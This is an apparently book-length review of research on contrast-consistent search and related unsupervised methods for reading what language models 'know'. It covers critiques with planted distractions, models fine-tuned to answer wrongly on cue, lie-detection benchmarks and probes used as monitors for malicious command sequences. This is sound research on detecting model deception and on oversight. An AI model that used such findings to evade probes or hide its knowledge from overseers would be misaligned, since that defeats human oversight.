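Burns replied to Roger in a comment under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* and agreed with most of the post. He accepted that researchers should compare CCS with random probes because 50% is a misleading baseline. He admitted that the caption should have mentioned the training data, and the current version of the paper mentions it. He welcomed the results on GPT-J and agreed that nobody yet knew whether the feature CCS finds corresponds to a model's beliefs. He had already made that last point in his companion post, where he also reported that CCS seemed less consistent on models of GPT-J's type.

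He objected to Roger's remark that CCS beats random probes, but not by a huge margin. He pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the number of errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

Burns responded to the twenty probes by saying that "we definitely weren't claiming to find a uniquely good direction". The earlier texts support him. In the companion post, he had already warned that CCS might find a truth-like feature other than the intended one, and had suggested searching repeatedly for further features, much as Roger later did.

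Burns had also conjectured publicly that truth-like features would be few, which Roger's twenty bits seem to contradict. The conjecture was about future models with superhuman knowledge, so a test on UnifiedQA could not refute it directly. Burns instead argued that Roger had counted the wrong thing. He cared about how many functionally different features there were, and he suspected there was just one. Twenty probes can point in twenty directions and still sort statements into the same two groups. For example, if every true statement had the activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1), three probes that each read a different number would be at right angles to one another but would all give the same correct answers.

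This reply disputes the metric, and it is a good one because a test could show it to be wrong. Someone could run the twenty probes on statements where the truth differs from popular opinion and see whether their outputs differ. Roger's results could not settle the matter because his datasets contain ordinary questions, on which truth and popular opinion mostly agree. Burns himself suggested a different experiment, which was to sort the statements into two groups with CCS and see whether the difference between the groups' average activations gives a better direction.

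Burns was less convincing when he cited another of Roger's findings. Roger had removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the averages for true and false statements, and the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes had fallen to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally one truth-like feature. Other readers replied in the same discussion that the effect may be a matter of linear algebra, because a linear probe will usually struggle to separate two groups once they have the same average, however many features originally distinguished them.

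Burns found the test loss interesting but thought accuracy "quite a bit more important overall". He regarded CCS as a way of clustering statements and argued that the split between training and test data is not essential for clustering. Because CCS needs no labels, a researcher can fit it on the same questions she wants answered.

That argument has some merit, and the paper had reported accuracies throughout. But a researcher can compute accuracy only when she knows the answers. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions whose answers she doesn't know. There she can judge the method only by its loss, which they also used to choose the best of ten runs. If a low training loss does not carry over to new questions, and a detector of the word "not" can also achieve one, then a low loss gives her little reason to trust the method's answers.

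The emphasis on clustering was also newer than the point about uniqueness. The paper presents clustering methods as alternatives to CCS. But when a reader of the companion post had asked Burns how he arrived at the method, he had said that he began with clustering, came to think it was not really the right way to look at the problem, and searched for consistency instead. He also told Roger that the ability of CCS to generalise to new data was of secondary importance, although in the paper this ability had been the main evidence that CCS finds truth and not some quirk of a dataset. Discounting failures on new data for this reason means discounting the successes as well.

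### What outside readers made of it

Paul Christiano, a coauthor of the debate proposal, had raised a related worry before any of these checks, in a comment on the companion post. He was not a complete outsider, since Burns and colleagues thank him for discussions. He was unsurprised that CCS could compete with asking the model, because he expected activations to contain clean features close to whatever the model was about to output. He thought it more informative to ask how far CCS could improve on asking, and estimated that it covered about half of the distance to a labelled probe. In the averages above, which use the adjusted version of asking directly, it covers nearer a quarter, or 4.0 points out of 16.5.

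Burns had written that there was a lot of "low-hanging fruit" in improving the method. Christiano agreed that there was much room for improvement, but answered that weak results also affect whether there is strong evidence for the underlying conjecture that models represent truth in a simple way. He still thought the conjecture more likely than not.

The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed the work in early 2024, when the critics' results were already available. He credited Burns with doing experiments on a problem that others had thought hopeless, and judged that the companion post represented the evidence accurately. He found the paper itself somewhat overstated. In particular, Burns and his coauthors repeatedly described CCS as using no labels, but they had used the test answers to decide which of the two groups to call true. Chan also agreed with Emmons about the contrast pairs,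 and concluded that CCS in its original form did not look especially promising for finding out what models know.

Chan's comparison is relevant to how fair the narrowing was. Burns had already set out the most important limits, but in a blog post for specialists, while the paper's abstract described the work as an initial step towards discovering what models know. Roger observed that people had often got carried away with the paper's results, and a reader who knew only the abstract could easily have done so.

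The paper did state one of the limits, which was that Burns and colleagues had not tested CCS on models that lie. They knew of no suitable test and proposed developing one as a good challenge for later work. Researchers have since built several, and have found them hard to pass and hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (2026) cites the Liars' Bench benchmark, on which two other leading kinds of lie detector performed close to chance in many settings. It also cites doubts about whether models trained to lie hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. Until those doubts are resolved, researchers cannot tell whether a detector that fails a test missed a lie or had no lie to detect.

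## The banana and shed experiment: was the test of contrast-consistent search artificial?

In December 2022, the month contrast-consistent search (CCS) appeared, the blogger Robert Huben asked whether it might pick up odd features instead of truth. Huben gave the example of a slightly unreliable record of a text's last word, which would survive the normalisation step and still give a very low loss. Burns answered by email that "it also empirically just seems like the method works", and Huben accepted this. Burns was relying on experience with ordinary datasets and gave no reason to expect the same result on other data.

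A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reported data on which CCS found something other than truth. The six researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had hoped to use the method to detect deception by comparing what a model knows with what it says. In a talk of the same name, Varma (2024) recalled that they were "initially pretty optimistic".

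### Every set of answers has a perfect probe

The paper begins with a short proof. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, for example according to whether the question has an even number of letters. Then define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its CCS loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

which is the lowest possible, and the averaged prediction that CCS uses as its answer is h. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, so each of the 1,024 has a probe with a perfect loss, and only one set is correct.

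A second theorem covers realistic probes, whose outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The outputs now add up to 0.9 instead of 1.1, which is equally far from 1, so the consistency term does not change. The original confidence term would change slightly because it rewards only outputs near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected version that also rewards outputs near 1. With that correction, reversing the answers to some questions and not others can produce any set of answers without changing the loss.

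The theorems extend Levinstein and Herrmann's argument about consistency to properties unrelated to truth, which undercuts the original explanation of why CCS should work. But they concern probes in the abstract, so they do not show that a linear probe on a real model's activations can produce any given set of answers, or that CCS would find a wrong one.

### How CCS came to separate bananas from sheds

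To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews from one of the datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, labelled "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added the word "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the rest, so the extra word carried no information about the review.

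The CCS loss penalises a probe that detects only the extra word. If a probe outputs 1 for every text ending in "Shed", it labels both of the contradictory claims in a pair as true, and the loss is as high as it can be. But a probe can also combine the extra word with the label. For example, it can output 1 when the label is "negative" or the text ends in "Shed", but not both. This combination is called "exclusive or", or XOR.

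| Extra word | Output for the "positive" text | Output for the "negative" text | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs in every pair add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. Yet the averaged prediction is 1 for every review with "shed" and 0 for every review with "banana", whatever the review said.

Subtracting averages does not prevent this. Half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" texts end in each word, so the XOR has the same average in both groups. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, added that a stricter version of this step would be hard to devise, because the probe that CCS is supposed to find is also an XOR. On film reviews, a probe for correct answers outputs 1 when exactly one of "the label is negative" and "the review is positive" is true. A step that removed the XOR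 involving the final word could easily remove this one too.

The main experiment used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS 50 times from different random starting weights. They also tried the top principal component and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. The principal component and k-means instead separated reviews containing "banana" from those containing "shed" with high accuracy. The CCS runs were divided, with a substantial number reaching 100% on that distinction.

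Results on other models and datasets were less uniform. T5, one of the models Burns and colleagues had tested, behaved much like Chinchilla on film reviews and on yes-or-no questions about a passage, though with lower accuracy throughout. On a third dataset, which asks for the topic of a text, the simpler methods applied to Chinchilla still mostly found the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found it and sometimes found the extra word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the extra word, although some CCS runs on it still learned to distinguish banana from shed.

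One difference from the original procedure might have affected the CCS results. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported every run. However, the theorems give no reason to expect the lowest-loss run to be the truthful one.

### A character with opinions

Farquhar and colleagues accepted that nobody's data would contain anything as drastic as the banana and the shed. They made their next tests progressively more natural.

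In one experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the researchers added the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then the words "I think it is" and the label. When applied to Chinchilla, CCS and the simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. A single mention of her view was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, but the researchers had to repeat it for T5-FLAN-XXL, where they used five mentions.

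The result has a less troubling reading. If everyone copies Alice, whoever says "I think it is" will probably agree with her too, so a model that predicts text should predict her answer. Farquhar and colleagues also noted that the probe might simply detect whether the label repeats Alice's word, rather than track an opinion.

Another test left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to pick the topic of a text from two choices, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt showed Alice answering some examples and described her as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics, so they had not failed across the board. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with or without the anti-capitalist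 Alice.

This experiment is closer to real use, since no planted word marks the wrong answer. But the last line of each text says which choice Alice makes, such as "Choice 1". Read literally, that line is true when it matches what Alice would say, even if she is wrong about the topic. A probe that tracked Alice's answer could therefore be detecting whether the line is true. The test still exposes a practical problem, because a user who wanted the actual topic would get Alice's answer instead and couldn't tell from the loss.

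### Changes of wording, and two simpler methods

In their least artificial experiment, Farquhar and colleagues planted no distracting feature in the text. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to invite common misconceptions, paired each with a true or a false answer, and asked whether the answer was true. They compared this plain prompt with one that earlier researchers had written to improve models' answers, in which a Professor Smith receives instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. A third prompt included the same instructions but didn't mention the professor.

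On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for the principal component and k-means. On T5 most results were near chance with all three prompts, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the differences were less systematic. The researchers argued that a method for detecting truth should not depend on whether someone has asked the model to be literal. A defender could answer that the instruction changes what the model computes about each question, and that no probe can detect what the model has not computed. But a researcher still could not tell which wording to trust on questions that nobody can answer.

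The paper also compared CCS with simpler methods, k-means and principal component analysis. At every layer of Chinchilla the researchers examined, both did at least as well as CCS, and their results varied less from run to run. This supports Emmons's earlier argument that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal component always agreed more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. This comparison is weaker evidence, because any two reasonable methods that read the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard questions.

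### Can a linear probe compute an exclusive or?

Sam Marks, who had studied how models represent truth, doubted for a geometric reason that the banana and shed result was possible. If a model stores the label and the extra word as two separate facts, the four kinds of text sit at the corners of a square, and the XOR of the two facts puts opposite corners in the same group. A straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, or 75%. A linear probe can do better only if the activations contain a further direction for the XOR itself.

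Shah replied that Chinchilla does contain such a direction, and guessed that this is common in neural networks. Marks (2024) set out to prove Shah wrong in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, but conceded the point.

Marks took statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. There is no obvious reason for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B to compute the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word not", which is true when exactly one of the two holds. Yet linear probes predicted this XOR from the model's activations with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on statements not used to fit them. Probes also succeeded on texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer beat the 75% baseline,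 so the XOR direction came from training, not chance.

Readers tested the finding in the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* One used a different model and Amazon product reviews, and got over 90% accuracy on each of two features but no more than 75% on their XOR. Others reported that Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only at its last layer and at one point in its training. Another reader asked why some of the probes for the shuffled model had scored well below 50%. Participants traced this to how Marks had split a small dataset, and Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 texts.

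The exchange therefore answered one objection to the theorems by showing that linear probes can represent at least some of the bad solutions. Marks showed this on a second model, with an experiment meant to show the opposite. The DeepMind results had already implied it for Chinchilla, since a linear probe could not otherwise have told every banana from every shed. The exchange did not establish that models encode every XOR. If models encoded every XOR as strongly as the basic features, a probe fitted to film reviews should fail completely on product reviews, and probes often carry over better than that.

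Shah's explanation was that models encode XORs more faintly than basic features. Marks's measurements fit this. The presence of "not" accounted for the largest variation in the activations and "Alice" for the third largest, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction on. This gives CCS some protection on ordinary data, because the XOR of the label with some incidental pattern may be too faint to compete with the right answer. The banana and the shed could be encoded more strongly because the researchers had put them at the end of the text, where CCS reads the activations.

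Marks also suggested that the original probes might have succeeded without detecting truth in any general sense. A small model might encode whether exactly one of "the review contains 'great'" and "the label is positive" is true, and a probe could classify many film reviews correctly by combining facts like this one.

### Does Chinchilla have knowledge of its own?

A reader of the blog post that accompanied the paper raised another objection, about the choice of model. Chinchilla is a base model, which means its developers trained it only to predict text. The reader argued that such a model merely imitates the many people who wrote its training data, so it has no secret knowledge for CCS to miss, and finding Alice's opinion instead is not a failure.

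A second reader disagreed, giving the example of a story in which children go to the kitchen for cookies that their father has secretly eaten. The children expect cookies but will find none. To predict the next sentence, a model needs some record of whether the cookies are still there, separate from what the characters believe.

One of the paper's authors replied that they chose Chinchilla for technical and organisational reasons. They had planned to study models trained to act as agents, but ran into problems with CCS first. He agreed that the absence of such models was "a significant limitation" of the experiments, though he expected the conceptual argument to hold for them too. This limitation matters because T5-FLAN-XXL, the only model in the paper with broadly similar training, was also the hardest to distract.

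The objection also weakens the defenders' own evidence for CCS. Most of the models on which Burns and colleagues reported successes were not trained to act as assistants either. If base models have no knowledge of their own, then CCS did not discover any in GPT-J or T5, and its accuracy there shows only that it can sort reviews and news stories.

### Planted features and natural ones

How much the charge of artificiality matters depends on which claim the experiment is meant to test. One clear counterexample is enough to damage the claim that CCS works because truth is logically consistent, and that counterexample can use a planted feature. Once "banana" and "shed" were added, the loss did not favour the review's sentiment over the planted words. A proponent who dismissed the test as artificial would also have to explain why film reviews were a fair test when CCS succeeded on them, since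 the correct answer may have been the most prominent thing that varied from pair to pair in those datasets.

The charge is much stronger against the prediction that CCS will fail in ordinary use. An experimenter who plants a strong distraction learns what CCS does when one is present, but not how often real data contain one. Farquhar and colleagues argued in their blog post that real distractions may be patterns nobody has noticed, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". That is plausible, but they did not show it happening. Their only evidence without a planted distraction was the effect of wording on TruthfulQA, which was clear mainly on one model.

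The critics had looked for more natural evidence and reported finding none. They wrote a set of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and expected CCS to pick up the beliefs of a person with that stance. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. This negative result bore directly on the critics' main worry about future systems, that a model will represent the beliefs of many different people and groups in the same consistent form as its own.

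They responded much like a proponent whose method has failed a test, suggesting that the experiment had been too messy to settle the matter. Most of them still gave their hypothesis a probability of about 90 to 95%, and one gave it 75%. But they published the failure and said it had lowered their confidence.

They thought it over 95% likely that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and 70% likely that the wider family of methods that search for consistency without labels would not. The second figure is lower because a future method might use a property more specific to knowledge than consistency between a statement and its negation.

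The critics' blog post also listed findings that would change their minds. The last concerned their main disagreement with Burns and colleagues, who the critics thought had given no evidence that the features CCS recovers include a model's own knowledge. High accuracy on ordinary questions could not settle this, so the critics wanted test problems on which the model's knowledge differs from a character's opinion. They had not managed to build a natural one themselves, and tests of CCS on more natural data came only in 2026.

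## Improved versions of contrast-consistent search and how they fared

Burns called contrast-consistent search (CCS) a prototype and expected that researchers could easily improve it. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups tried to test it better, repair it or replace it, mostly in response to faults its critics had found. Burns, Roger and Marks, who had taken different sides in the earlier arguments, coauthored one replacement.

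### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

The critics at Google DeepMind wanted test problems on which a model's knowledge differs from a character's opinion. In the same month, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) published twelve sets of such problems in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Nora Belrose, whose ideas Roger and Emmons had used, co-wrote the paper.

They fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes one systematic error when the name is Bob. In one set, Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. In another, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 24 + 31 = 65. Since the researchers know both characters' answers, they can check whether a probe's predictions match the truth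 or the model's output.

In the main test, they fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They then worked out how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth each method had recovered:

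share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that has learned Bob's answers scores 0.53 (the floor), and one that has learned the right answers from Alice's prompts scores 0.87 (the ceiling).

| Method | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 0.75 | not applicable |

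The first column is encouraging for CCS, which recovered over half of the gap on questions that the model was answering wrongly. Its probes also rarely switched to Bob's answers. These models apparently represent the truth internally even when they have been trained to output something else.

The second column is more damaging. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on the questions they wanted answered, as Burns had recommended, it recovered only 15% of the gap. They concluded that CCS and the principal component "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 0.67 to about zero when the questions were phrased in many different ways, while the labelled probe's share fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

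### Sorting the data before removing averages

The banana and shed experiment showed that CCS can pick up a prominent extra word instead of the truth. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the normalisation step. Their version has three stages.

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair. This keeps what the texts share, such as the extra word, and cancels much of what distinguishes them.
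2. Let a clustering algorithm sort the pairs into groups by these averages.
3. Normalise the "positive" and the "negative" texts separately within each group, then fit CCS as before.

If the algorithm puts all the "banana" reviews in one group, subtracting the averages removes the XOR of the label and the extra word, the feature that had misled CCS. This works because the XOR has one value for every "positive" text in the group and the opposite value for every "negative" text. The correct answer remains because "positive" is right for some of these reviews and wrong for others.

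The table gives the accuracy in percent for film reviews on Mistral 7B.

| Distraction | CCS, original | CCS, by cluster | Principal component, original | Principal component, by cluster | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

This is an improvement, but it depends on how the algorithm clusters the reviews. As Shah had pointed out, the correct answer is also an XOR, so if the algorithm sorted the reviews by sentiment, the third stage would remove the correct answer too. Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that they assume the averages contain nothing related to knowledge. They thought this held in practice but needed further study.

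They did not claim to have solved the problem of prompt wording. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the prompt about Professor Smith. With clustering, it scored 65% and 76%.

Some of their results also favoured the original CCS. They generally found weaker distraction effects than the DeepMind researchers had. When they repeated the experiment in which Alice's opinion is only implied, CCS did well on all three models they tried, with either kind of normalisation. The earlier failure may therefore have depended on the model.

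### An exact solution in place of a random start

CCS can also give different results from run to run because it starts from random weights. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it 30 times on each of nine datasets with the model Llama-2-7B. On one dataset about whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

Schouten and Bloem looked for the cause by removing each half of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where the full loss gave 87% to 100% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave only 60% to 70%. Burns and colleagues had attributed the method's success to the logical consistency of truth, so this result counts against their explanation. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Without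 it, a probe can settle on a direction in which they barely vary. Its outputs are then all close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to 1 without carrying any information.

What matters, they argued, is that the two scores in a pair, s₊ and s₋, cancel out better than their size alone would predict. For a direction of fixed length, this amounts to making the following quantity as low as possible:

E[(s₊ + s₋)²] − E[s₊²] − E[s₋²] = 2E[s₊s₋]

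The result is lowest when the two scores are large and have opposite signs. Apart from its sign, the result is the last term of the formula Emmons had used to explain the top principal component. The exact solution is an eigenvector, which standard linear algebra can find without a random start.

The new method matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was stable, with 94% accuracy on Amazon reviews and 87% on film reviews. Where CCS was unstable, the new method scored between CCS's best and worst runs. It therefore removes the instability without improving accuracy.

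Its main benefit is diagnostic. The calculation produces further directions, each with an eigenvalue that shows how strongly the pairs differ along it. One eigenvalue stood out on the datasets where CCS was reliable, but the eigenvalues were closer together where CCS was erratic, which suggests that the pairs there differed in more than one way.

One such dataset was COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning. One of its questions is whether someone is more likely to confront or to smile at a man who cuts into a queue. Schouten and Bloem found that the top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, a distraction nobody had planted. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. The eigenvalues can reveal such a problem without any labels, but they do not show which direction represents truth.

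Schouten and Bloem also suggested that finding features other than truth can be an advantage, since it makes CCS more widely applicable. Repurposing CCS in this way may help researchers who study how models work, but it does not help anyone who needs to know whether a model believes a statement.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped probes altogether. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, and then trains the model on those labels. It gives a labelled dataset D the score

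U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ its label and α a constant. The sum, which they call mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label after seeing all the others. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct.

The search typically begins with eight examples with random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, has the model label it based on the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it does not get stuck.

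The table gives accuracy in percent on three tasks, using Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The given labels are the benchmark's correct answers in the first two rows and the judgements of ordinary human annotators in the third. The comparison with CCS is somewhat uneven because ICM retrains the model, while CCS only fits a linear probe to it.

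A fourth task came closer to the original purpose of CCS, because the model was better at it than people were. The task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training with correct labels.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. An appendix gives a less favourable comparison of the two reward models, the systems that score replies during training. With 5,000 examples, the ICM reward model did slightly better than the human-supervised one on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues explained that ICM can only draw out abilities a model already has. They still expected it to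 outperform human supervision on future models with broadly superhuman abilities, though nobody can test this yet.

They disclosed another limit. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. Their blog summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, added that ICM could not handle long inputs, a problem they later addressed with a modified version.

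Wen and colleagues presented mutual predictability as an answer to the DeepMind critics, who had shown that many features satisfy logical consistency. It is unclear how it answers them, because arbitrary labels can also predict one another. A model that has seen twenty reviews labelled by whether they end in "banana" or "shed" could easily label the next one. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), mutual predictability roughly measures how coherent a set of answers is for the model, if there are many questions and they depend only weakly on one another. A common set of mistaken beliefs can also be coherent, so it could score well on this measure.

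### How much of the success was due to the algorithm?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Roger, then found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) that simpler methods often did as well. When the task was to choose the better reply, showing the model a single example with a random label came within a percentage point of showing it correctly labelled examples. On this task and the maths task, training a model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, almost matched training on correct labels.

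It did not on the misconceptions task, where ICM had looked most impressive. But the researchers suspected a leak there, because the contradiction check required two answers to get the same label exactly when both were true or both were false, which passes on information from the answer key.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code and settings. On the reply task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the run finished. Someone without correct labels would not know when to stop. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, another researcher replicating the work thought consistency mattered much more than mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues had considered the most important part. A probe based on mutual predictability performed about as well as CCS.

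These findings weaken the favourable results for every method in this family. If random labels and first guesses nearly reach the ceiling, the benchmarks cannot show that a method would work on questions people are unable to answer. Shrivastava and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and called for harder tests.

### Three harder conditions

Five of the six soon published such tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to examine three conditions that they expected in real use and that ordinary benchmarks lack.

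They tested CCS, the principal component and several ways of prompting. One of these, bootstrapping, uses the model's own answers as examples in the next round. They used it instead of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They also trained a probe on labelled examples of an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) and tested it on hard tasks.

The first condition is that some feature is more prominent than truth. The researchers took maths problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a sentence in which a professor endorses one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense mostly by less than 2.

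Two other datasets already contained a competing feature. One consists of political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated in the dataset. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were a group of methods that combine many principal components, so the activations did contain some information about accuracy. The other dataset consists of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

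The second condition is imbalanced data, such as the mostly harmless behaviour that a monitor for rule-breaking will see. There was good reason to expect CCS to fail here. If every solution in the training data is wrong, then all the texts that call a solution true are false, and all the texts that call one false are true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the truth along with the wording.

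On the maths data, this expectation was only half right. CCS and the principal component did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, which surprised the researchers, but significantly worse when all were right. The second case is closer to monitoring, where almost nothing is wrong.

The researchers also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run a malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe fitted on number comparisons, which does not use these sequences, reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller. In a blog post on the same work, Canavan and colleagues reported that performance was low even on balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as length.

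The third condition is that some questions have no definite answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. To test this, they measured how much of the variation in a method's scores comes from the maths. This share is 50% if the method treats both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it stays undecided on all the political ones. Every method without labels for the task itself stayed below 60%. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, while bootstrapping marked all politically liberal answers as correct. These results are a concern for work such as Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, which applies ICM to moral judgements.

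Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined the two kinds of training, using unlabelled hard questions to supply candidate features and labelled easy questions to help exclude the wrong ones. The second combined the predictions of 128 or 256 different probes, in the hope that truth was among the features they detected. Both helped in some cases. Combining principal components, for instance, avoided the influence of political leaning but not that of toxicity. But no technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The researchers also tried cluster normalisation on the problems with the professor, with no appreciable gain.

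### Were these tests less artificial?

In the political statements and the news comments, the competing feature was part of the material, so defenders of CCS cannot object that nobody's data look like that, as they could with the banana and shed experiment. The DeepMind critics had tried and failed to show that CCS would pick up a political stance, but Canavan and colleagues succeeded with a related test. Their results for tense and punctuation, however, support the defenders' view that an incidental pattern often does little harm.

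Canavan and colleagues considered most of their datasets much more realistic than earlier ones, but admitted that some were not very realistic. They singled out the mixture of maths and politics, subjects so different that some methods simply learned to tell them apart. The professor's opinion is also a planted feature. They did not test methods that retrain the model, so a supporter of ICM can fairly say that the full algorithm has not failed these tests. They also did not study a model that deliberately interferes with attempts to read its knowledge.

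### Progress with the algorithm and with the idea

By Lakatos's standard of successful new predictions, research on the CCS algorithm made some progress in explaining how it behaves. Schouten and Bloem used their account of what the loss rewards to find a cause of the algorithm's instability and an unplanned distraction in COPA. Researchers made much less progress in finding out what models know. Cluster normalisation worked against the distractions it was designed for but not against the professor, and the exact solution was no more accurate than CCS.

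The broader idea of eliciting knowledge without labels has a better record. Wen and colleagues predicted that a model could learn as much from labels it generated itself as from human ones. This prediction could easily have failed, but it held on several benchmarks. The success of much simpler methods suggests that the result is mainly due to language models already representing concepts such as mathematical correctness quite clearly, and is weaker evidence for the value of searching for coherence.

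The idea has not yet achieved its original purpose of getting true answers where people cannot check them. Canavan and colleagues pointed out that failures there could go unnoticed until they did serious damage. In the discussion under the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, one of the researchers said it would be exciting if a technique solved 90% of the problem on realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people.

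## Sparse autoencoders against simple linear probes

Contrast-consistent search looks for one feature, truth, in a model's activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of finding all of a model's features at once, without naming them first. In early 2025, two teams that shared some members compared SAEs with linear probes, a much older method that needs far less compute, and found that the probes performed better.

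### How a sparse autoencoder works

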